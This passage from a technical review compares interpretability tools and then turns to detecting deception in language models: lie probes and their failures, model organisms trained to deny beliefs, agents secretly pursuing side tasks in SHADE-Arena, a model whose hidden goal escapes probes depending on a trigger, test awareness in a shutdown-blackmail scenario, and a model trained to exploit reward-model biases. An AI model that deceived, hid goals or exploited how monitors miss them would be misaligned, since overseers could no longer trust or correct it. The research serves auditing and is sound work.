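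When the scores from CausalGym's control with arbitrary answers are subtracted, DAS does no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes, so its higher raw score is poor evidence that it locates variables better. Some conclusions still hold. For example, the path that CausalGym reported for the information about "No" in Pythia-1B also appears with whole-state patching.

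Benchmarks that measure accuracy can hide the excess, since two methods that get every answer right may change the output by very different amounts. Scoring higher than whole-state patching isn't always suspicious, since RAVEL penalizes the side effects of copying the whole activation.

Comparing the size of a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is not enough alone to prove the direction right or wrong. In the three-value network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it shows no excess. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated does show one, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation.

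### Matching the source run's predictions

One remedy is to stop rewarding ever larger effects. In 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed CDAS, which makes the same swaps as DAS but trains the network's patched predictions to match its full set of next-token predictions on the source input. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

where p and q are the two sets of predictions and m is their average.

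Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on the source input and one alternative 0.4. If the swap raises the right answer's probability to 0.9, cross-entropy on that answer falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the divergence rises from zero to about 0.06. With the divergence as the training objective, overshooting no longer lowers the loss. Bao and colleagues call the divergence "a weaker but more faithful supervision signal".

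The remedy works well at the last activation, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 T with CDAS, depending on the model. It helps much less inside the network, because the target is still the prediction from the whole source input, even at a place that contributes nothing to that prediction. Of 4,630 places where whole-state patching had no clear effect, CDAS produced one at 3,720 and ordinary DAS at 4,300. Matching the network's predictions prevents overshooting, but the tool can still change the output through a route the network doesn't use.

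### Checks on a learned effect

No single check shows that an effect is the network's own, because each can miss some of the failures described above.

| Check | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation at the same place | An effect that is too large, or in a place the network doesn't use | A wrong direction with an effect of the right size |
| Remove the part that later layers can't read | An illusion that depends on a disconnected part | A hidden pathway that later layers can read |
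| Repeat the search on a network with random weights | A map that does the computation itself | A false route that exists only in the trained network |
| Compare patched activations with natural ones | Activations the network never computes | A small departure with a large effect |
| Repeat the swap in other contexts | Side effects that the first test missed | Side effects in contexts nobody tried |

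As a first check, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the learned effect to the whole-state effect, along with the share of the learned effect that remains when attention is fixed. This takes at most five runs of the network per test pair, less computation than the other checks. They also patch the place and one other part of the sentence at the same time, in case the effect depends on both. An effect that depends on three or more parts could still look like one the tool created.

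A convincing case would also include evidence of how the signal travels through the network. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that the heads known to send the signal write along that direction and the heads known to use it read from that direction. This evidence doesn't depend on the DAS loss, but it was available only because other researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism by hand. Whole-state patching requires less prior knowledge, but it needs a pair of inputs on which the network behaves differently. If neither input triggers a hidden behaviour, copying the whole activation will show no effect, even at a place the network would use for that behaviour.

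## How well each tool answers questions it was not trained for

Auditors often need a tool to answer questions that its training did not cover. Only experiments can show whether training on reconstruction or on causal effects makes a tool better at this. Defenders of reconstruction argue that training on effects makes it worse, because the tool can discard information that rarely affects the output. But reconstruction is also a narrow task, since it trains a tool only to copy activations.

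### What SAEBench measures

Researchers have mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats accurate reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, and evaluates more than 200 SAEs on eight tests.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the activation |
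| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts which texts activate a latent, given a written description of it |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that reads only a few latents, often just one, identifies a known concept |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate and leaves the others alone |
| Feature absorption | Whether the latents for a word's first letter respond to every word with that letter |
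| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents stops a biased classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms that class's probe more than the probes for other classes |

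The absorption test compares two contributions to a letter's direction in the activation. M comes from the main latents for that letter and A comes from all the others:

absorption = A / (A + M)

If a latent for "starts with S" contributes 1 and a latent for "snake" contributes 3, absorption on that word is 0.75. SAEBench reports one minus the average, so a higher score is better.

Of the eight tests, only loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning run the network with altered activations. The other five need only recorded activations. Two of those, SCR and TPP, delete latents, but they measure the effect on a probe the researchers trained, so they don't show whether the network uses the property the probe detects.

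No SAE design came first on every test. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, so the smallest has to roughly reconstruct the activations by itself. They reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading designs but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at the usual levels of sparsity. Enlarging the dictionary generally improved reconstruction and description scores, but it made absorption worse and, for most designs, lowered SCR.

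A specialised tool can score higher on RAVEL. A version of multi-task DAS, trained on the swaps that RAVEL scores, reached 0.87, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.71 for a published SAE on Gemma-2-2B. But DAS has to learn a new subspace for every attribute, and it doesn't produce a dictionary that an auditor could use for other subjects.

### Adding the output loss at the end

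Karvonen asked whether an SAE needs the output loss throughout training. The method trains on squared error first, then switches to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

Recalculating α at every step keeps the two terms equal and the total as large as the squared error alone, so engineers can keep the sparsity penalty they chose for the first stage. For example, if the squared error is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.002, α is 250. The second stage uses 0.5% to 10% of a typical training budget.

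This short stage cut the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, it matched or beat end-to-end training on the same 500 million tokens and took about half the time. With 20 active latents it did worse, but it was still improving when training stopped.

Much of the gain seems to come from a simple correction. Karvonen found that changing each of the SAE's weight matrices by a rank-2 update, which is built from only two pairs of vectors, gave more than half of the benefit. A small linear map or network placed after the SAE gave about 60%. Adding either of these to an SAE that had already been through the short stage barely helped, so they probably all fix the same error. A rank-2 update is unlikely to give thousands of latents new meanings, so a lower cross-entropy increase is weak evidence that an SAE has found features that matter more to the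 network.

On SAEBench, the short stage had mixed effects. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP but getting worse on RAVEL and unlearning. Karvonen suggests that the ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct activations less accurately and the penalty shrinks their latents.

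The SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, although their cross-entropy was about the same. This happened even though their loss included squared error at the SAE's own layer. Braun and colleagues leave that term out of both their end-to-end losses, so this result doesn't directly apply to their SAEs.

### Explaining the lower scores

Karvonen's first explanation is that the training data was not shuffled. Engineers normally shuffle activations for ordinary SAEs, but end-to-end training has to process whole passages, so each batch is full of neighbouring tokens with similar activations. This explanation looks doubtful because, in this comparison, the SAE trained only on squared error saw the same passages in the same order. The explanation therefore works only if unshuffled data harms end-to-end training more than ordinary training. Karvonen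 also raised the batch size from 2 passages to 32 in the short second stage, and the SAEBench scores hardly changed. Nobody has repeated that check for a full end-to-end run.

End-to-end SAEs may also learn different features that happen to preserve the same predictions. This fits the earlier finding that plain end-to-end SAEs trained with two different random seeds have little in common.

Karvonen also suggests that the tests favour concepts that are easy to name and separate, so end-to-end SAEs might be more faithful to the network's computation and still score lower. This is quite plausible for SCR and TPP, which normally add the SAE's original error back to the activation after deleting latents. If an SAE captures 70% of the signal for gender, deleting all its gender latents leaves the other 30% in the error, where a probe can still read it. An SAE would therefore lose points for dropping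 part of the signal, even if it did so because the network makes little use of that part.

Chanin found further problems with both tests, SCR and TPP. On artificial activations with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents deleted, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. For TPP with 10 latents deleted, the correlation was −0.03. On a real model, both scores fell during training with 500 latents deleted. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

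| Test on which end-to-end SAEs did worse | Does it check the network's answers? | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Yes | Little noise, but no comparison with known features |
| Feature absorption | No | Not included |
| SCR | No | Failed |
| TPP | No | Failed |

Half of the apparent disadvantage therefore rests on tests that don't reliably measure quality. The RAVEL result is harder to dismiss, because it depends on the network's output after a swap. Repeated measurements of one SAE also agreed so closely that Chanin treats a difference of 0.004 in the overall score as reliable. The absorption result matters to anyone who uses latents as detectors, even if the dictionary is faithful in other ways.

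Still, SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers only six attributes of two kinds of entity. The models are also small, and Karvonen and colleagues found that patterns on the tests with labelled concepts differed substantially between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The gap may differ in size, or even in sign, in a frontier model.

### SAEs and PCDs on the same data

Huang and colleagues studied a somewhat larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, in their work on the predictive concept decoder (PCD). The PCD's concepts had stopped improving with more data. To find out why, they trained ordinary SAEs and SAEs with a KL loss on the model's activations, using the same web text. One version of the KL loss compared predictions at the tokens whose activations the SAE had reconstructed. The other compared predictions over the next 16 tokens, which is closer to the PCD's task.

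Each dictionary was judged on how well the activity of 400 randomly chosen concepts could be predicted from written descriptions, and on whether any single concept could identify a fact about the user, such as marital status.

With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the PCD with 16 active concepts beat ordinary SAEs with 16 or 50 active latents. With more data, the SAEs with 50 active latents overtook it, largely because the PCD levelled off. The KL-trained SAEs also levelled off, at around 72 million tokens, and became worse at covering facts about users. These SAEs share the PCD's focus on output but have no trained decoder, so that shared focus is the most likely cause of the plateau.

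Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL objective may be too easy. Once the predictions nearly match, the loss provides little further training signal, whereas squared error keeps penalizing every missing part of the activation. Consistent with this, a PCD trained to match Llama's own predictions levelled off earlier than one trained on the web text. Ordinary SAEs also gained more from extra active latents than KL-trained ones did, which suggests that the KL objective needs fewer latents but its training signal runs out sooner.

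The ordinary SAE also had the best dictionary for identifying injected concepts. For each concept, the researchers checked the descriptions of the 16 directions that best matched the injected vector. Both dictionaries reliably included related descriptions, but the SAE's list contained more directly relevant entries. The ranking reversed when a language model read the encoder's output. The PCD, whose encoder and decoder were trained together, answered questions about users well, while a decoder attached to the frozen SAE encoder did poorly on them.

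A different team found the same tradeoff on an 8-billion-parameter model with different measures, which makes it more likely to be real. The experiments show fairly well that training on output reduces coverage of concepts that people care about, but neither measure tests whether the network uses the missing concepts. The longest runs also used only 144 million tokens, while engineers often train SAEs on billions.

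### Preparing an activation oracle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also prepares a model well to be an activation oracle. They took the NLA's verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each copy to answer Pan and colleagues' questions about activations. For comparison, they gave the same questions to a model with no earlier training on activations and to models that had first learned to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation.

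Every verbalizer did better than the model with no preparation, so some of what NLA training teaches carries over to answering questions. But more reinforcement learning did not steadily improve the results. The verbalizer from the warm start sometimes beat the later ones, so reconstruction may have contributed less than Claude's summaries did.

Training on the simpler task of reproducing text often worked about as well and took less compute. It failed most clearly on a test about hints in a model's reasoning, where oracles trained on two or three million sequences tried to write out the preceding tokens instead of answering the question.

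Small differences between these oracles' scores mean little, because rewording a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. The researchers also fine-tuned on a single, narrow set of questions. For now, they don't consider NLA training the most practical way to prepare an oracle. In this comparison, reconstruction has no clear advantage over text prediction on new questions.

### Steering with readable latents

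Researchers also use SAE latents for a job that the SAE's loss does not reward, which is steering a model so that a chosen concept appears in its text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compare methods for this on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

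3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A separate task tests whether each method can detect the concept in a text.

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best detectors. SAEs were not competitive at either task. ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it, was competitive at both. So a tool trained on causal effects can still be good at reading activations if the loss also rewards reading. But ReFT-r1 needs labelled examples of each concept, so someone has to choose the concept first.

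The SAEs' poor results may be partly due to their labels. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so a latent with a wrong description would fail even if it steered well towards something else. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that SAEs performed nearly as well as low-rank fine-tuning on the benchmark when a supervised procedure chose and labelled the latents. The dictionaries apparently contained useful directions, but finding them required the kind of supervision that SAEs are meant to avoid.

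In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found only a weak correlation between how readable an SAE's latents were, measured by description scores, and how well it steered (Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298). Ignoring ties, the more readable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

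The researchers then selected latents by their effect. They amplified each latent and recorded the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, −log p falls from 0.69 to 0.11. They favoured latents that caused large changes in either direction. The table gives average steering scores out of 2.

| How the researchers chose latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
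|---|---|---|---|
| No selection by effect | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| An earlier measure of effect on the output | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in the top token's probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues describe the last row as a 52.52% improvement over the earlier measure. That figure appears to be the difference between two percentage gains over the unselected latents. The scores in the last row are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than those in the row above. They may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

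After this selection, the correlation between readability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. The study shows that readability and effectiveness are largely separate properties of a latent, though it doesn't compare reconstruction with output-based training. It also suggests a practical compromise in which researchers train on reconstruction without a question in mind and select latents by their effects once they have one, much as Marks and colleagues did to find circuits.

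### SAEs for a single subject

Another compromise is to keep the reconstruction loss but change the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary with about a billion active latents. If an auditor knows which subject matters, training on text about that subject takes much less compute.

To represent a new subject, engineers can continue training a general SAE on text about it, train a small SAE on that text from scratch, or train a small SAE on what the general one misses. In the third case, the general SAE already covers common properties such as parts of speech, so the small one can be used for the subject itself.

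On Gemma 2B, with textbooks in subjects such as physics and biology, the first two methods preserved the model's predictions slightly better than training an SAE on the general SAE's error. But continued training hardly changed the encoder, so the latents responded to the same texts as before and kept their old descriptions. The SAE trained on the error learned latents that were rarer in ordinary web text and less like those of the general SAE. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from also judged these latents more specific to the subject than those of an SAE trained from scratch.

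These results come from one small model and a few million tokens per subject. To use the approach, an auditor needs relevant text but, unlike with DAS, doesn't need a hypothesis about how the network works. An auditor who suspects deception could collect examples of it, though text about deception may be scarcer than textbooks. The approach is little help to an auditor who has no idea which subject to suspect.

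## Detecting deception and concealed beliefs

Researchers usually try to detect deception by training a linear probe on labeled examples. So far, these probes have mostly beaten tools trained on reconstruction, as one might expect. The harder problems are finding examples in which a model is really lying and getting a probe to recognize lies that differ from its training examples.

### Training a deception probe

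In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the probes that later studies mostly use as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The training examples come in pairs, in which the model states the same fact after two different instructions. The first is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the second replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The researchers supply the statement themselves and leave out the activations from its last few tokens, so the probe might be trained only on those from "The blue whale is the". This prevents it from learning to check whether the statement is true. Logistic regression then finds a direction w that predicts which instruction the model received.

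To score a new response with n tokens, the researchers average over its activations:

s = (1/n) Σ w·xₜ

The probe raises an alarm if its score s exceeds a threshold, which is set so that 1% of ordinary, harmless responses would trigger it. The false-alarm rate matters because lies are probably rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are lies. A probe that catches 73% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 73 correct ones.

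Studies often report the AUC instead, which doesn't depend on a threshold and can look much better. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of these claims at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from a second model that read the agents' transcripts, so it could detect signs of falsification in the text but not what the original agents privately represented.

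Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens from all the harmless responses, although the probe judges each response by its average token score. Setting the threshold on these averages instead reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

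### Unfamiliar lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten datasets, using the small model Gemma 2 9B. With the original pair of instructions, the AUC averaged 0.689 across the datasets but was 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say elsewhere. An AUC of 0.374 is worse than chance, meaning the probe usually scored honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

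Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples from nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate the two classes, but a direction that separates them on one dataset may not work on another. Some of the near-perfect probes may also have learned quirks of their dataset. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can be nearly perfect on familiar data and below chance elsewhere.

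Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The researchers then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average AUC only to 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe by its results on the test data. Even so, the results suggest that an auditor should identify the kind of deception that matters and train a probe on it.

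### Deciding when a model is lying

A test of a lie detector also needs correct labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Strategic deception here means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

A model can make a false statement as a reflex or as part of a role. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may learn only a response to the name, without aiming to mislead her. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, which suggests it was writing fiction. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts,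 it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Prompts can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think Gemini may have accepted the new identity, in which case saying "I am Qwen" would not be a lie.

Some researchers try to avoid the question of intent by detecting any statement the model believes to be false. This makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Labels based on the model's written reasoning help when the reasoning states the lie openly, but a detector tested only on such cases might fail on lies that the reasoning doesn't mention.

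Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples by training 13 model organisms to hold a belief and deny it. One kind is trained to believe that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, and its reasoning cites the user's sex. But it says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers also tested some organisms on unfamiliar tasks, where the gender organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as if they held the belief in 78% of cases.

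The table compares three detectors on these organisms and on models that were only prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
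| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scores lies higher than honest answers fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary text is nearly useless here. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught about 5% of the lies.

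Training a model to lie doesn't explain all of the decline. Apollo's probe also performed at chance when the researchers merely prompted a model to hide the user's gender, so it seems to miss this kind of lie however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning made the belief harder for that probe to detect. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

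### Larger probes and more varied training data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most of these, the conversation itself contradicts the false statement, so one set of labels works for any competent model. They also trained larger probes, including a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and tokens.

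To test a response, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply the answer themselves. The score is the difference between the probe's output after "Yes" and after "No", which cancels anything in the conversation that raises both outputs equally.

One test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a second task. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. The practical difference could be much larger, since at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the monitor did. The results kept improving with more training data, up to the full set.

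Two features of this comparison favor the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same episodes they used to measure recall, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse. The agent had also read instructions for the secret task, and the monitor could not see them. In the PCD's tests on hints and jailbreaks, the model under study had likewise read the relevant information in its text. A goal learned in training might be harder to find.

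They tested this on eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Reading the transcript isn't enough to tell whether one of these models is lying, because the same denial is true of one model and false of another. Denamganaï argues that these are the only cases in which reading a model's activations can provide more information than reading the transcript. The new probe's AUC was above 0.90 on five of the eight organisms, with a median of 0.908. However, the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning, which the probe was not given.

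A much simpler method performed just as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes", which produced a median AUC of 0.913. Although the model would have denied lying, the probability it gave to a confession still helped identify lies. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that the winner of part of a lie-detection competition used a similar method, scoring the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript. The method's reliability depends on the model, though. Cooney and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to secret objectives on 4 of 22 questions.

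The most worrying result for auditors comes from an organism that recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials at a 2% false-alarm rate when the system prompt described an enterprise customer, but flagged only 2% of denials when it described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who didn't know what triggered the behaviour could question the model at length and see no sign of it.

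### Probes and SAE latents

Probes fail on unfamiliar lies partly because they learn accidental features of their training data. Researchers hoped that SAEs would help, since a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts and testing them on prompts unlike the training ones. The SAE-based classifiers did worse than ordinary linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

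Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they found the SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

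The researchers tested whether adding SAEs to the available methods would improve results for someone who picks the best method for each task using separate validation data. They did this because trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have made SAEs look better than they are. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall than without SAEs.

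The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions. They tried as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs did better on some tasks, but had no average advantage under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

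Reading the latents' descriptions helped explain this last result. One classifier, meant to detect the phrase "living room", also used a latent for objects related to scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the latents by relevance and kept only the top one, the AUC on the changed test rose by 0.024, and by 0.052 on another task. So the descriptions helped repair a classifier built from SAE latents, though this doesn't show that the repaired classifier would beat an ordinary probe.

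SAEs also helped the researchers find mislabeled examples and misleading patterns in the datasets, and detect properties spread over several tokens. But when the researchers looked for simpler methods, they found some that achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that gains from SAEs repeatedly vanished when the researchers tried a stronger baseline. It also concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

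Kantamneni and colleagues do cite a few successes by others. In one, when labeled data were scarce, deleting SAE latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). In another, Marks and colleagues repaired the biased classifier.

### Judging tools by measurable tasks

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argues in an exchange with Marks, the lead author of the classifier study, that SAEs should be useful for tasks researchers care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than probes, but thinks a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept. He also cites failures on other tasks and known faults such as absorption, and thinks SAEs are now most promising for suggesting hypotheses.

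Marks replies that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few concepts, not whether the SAE has found the model's concepts. A comment in the same discussion similarly objects that a classifier built on SAE latents can express little that a direct probe can't, because each latent is close to a linear function of the activation and an SAE always loses some information. With clean labels for a known concept, the direct probe should be hard to beat.

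The commenter also suggests that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE that found the model's concept exactly would then lose points for that difference. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a fairer test, because the labels would come from the model's behaviour. A similar argument supports training tools to predict behaviour.

These replies are convincing about what the experiments show in principle, but they aren't a reason to use an SAE when good labels are available. The case for SAEs has to rest on problems where labels are missing. Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in discovering problems nobody anticipated, and most of the rest in known problems for which researchers can't collect data that isolates the cause. For example, researchers can't use labels to tell whether a model reports what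 it thinks is true or what it expects people to believe if the two agree on every example that people can check.

Another participant doubts that such problems will be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The classifier study was meant to illustrate the advantage of working without labels, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task is therefore easier than it had seemed, and is less confident that the method would work on harder tasks.

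The success of probes is also weak evidence for training on causal effects. Probes are trained on labels, without interventions, so these studies compare supervised training with reconstruction. A more relevant experiment would train one detector on labels and another on the effects of swapping activations between honest and deceptive runs, then test both on lies unlike those in training. None of the five standard methods used by Kantamneni and colleagues trains a detector on the effects of such swaps.

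### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Labels are especially hard to get for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because researchers can't observe the suspicion itself. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than it would in real use, and may not mention its suspicion. Researchers know which transcripts come from tests, but a probe trained on that distinction could learn to detect how tests are formatted rather than what the model believes.

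Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. However, the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

One such phrase is weak evidence, because NLAs often make false claims. The researchers therefore measured how often such phrases appeared and whether the rate changed when it should. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time.

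First, they compared tests with real use. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never voiced suspicion on 7 of those 10. The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Second, they added a vector to the model's activations, computed from the difference between a prompt that says the model is being tested and a similar prompt that doesn't. Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

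Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The 5% cutoff is less reliable than the direction of these changes. A judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts if its errors were independent, because one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. Two cases out of 50 are also compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the measure is useful only for comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is in a test.

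The blackmail evaluation is an exception, because the NLA found suspicion less often than the model voiced it. It was also the only evaluation where the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. The responses are thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss the few sentences that mention a test. But the descriptions of tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test either, so a larger sample might not solve the problem. The absence of suspicion in an NLA's output is therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

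Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that it may not be a belief about being tested. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or that it has the format of a benchmark, would respond to all three manipulations as such a belief would. The grading gives their objection some support. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one description that counted as awareness was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question". A model could recognize the style of a well-known benchmark without believing that it is being tested.

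Another weakness of the steering experiment is that the added vector comes from a prompt about testing. An NLA that detects the topic of an activation would therefore mention tests more often even if the model's belief had not changed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA to the simpler method of asking the model whether the transcript came from a test, because a direct question might lead the model to work out an answer it had not already reached, and because a deceptive model might answer falsely. Neither reason addresses the objection about artificial prompts. Researchers could address it by separating a prompt's appearance from its purpose. For example, they could compare exam questions that real students paste into a chat with natural-looking messages that contain good evidence of a test. If the NLA reported suspicion mainly for the exam questions, it would be measuring the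 prompt's style.

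## Auditing hidden goals

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no labels to train a probe on and no hypothesis to test, so tools trained on reconstruction, such as SAEs, should have an advantage. In the first audits, however, SAEs helped mainly when researchers had trained them on the same data that gave the model its goal.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, which imitate human judgment and score a chatbot's answers during its training. The researchers invented 52 of these biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on generated documents that present these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

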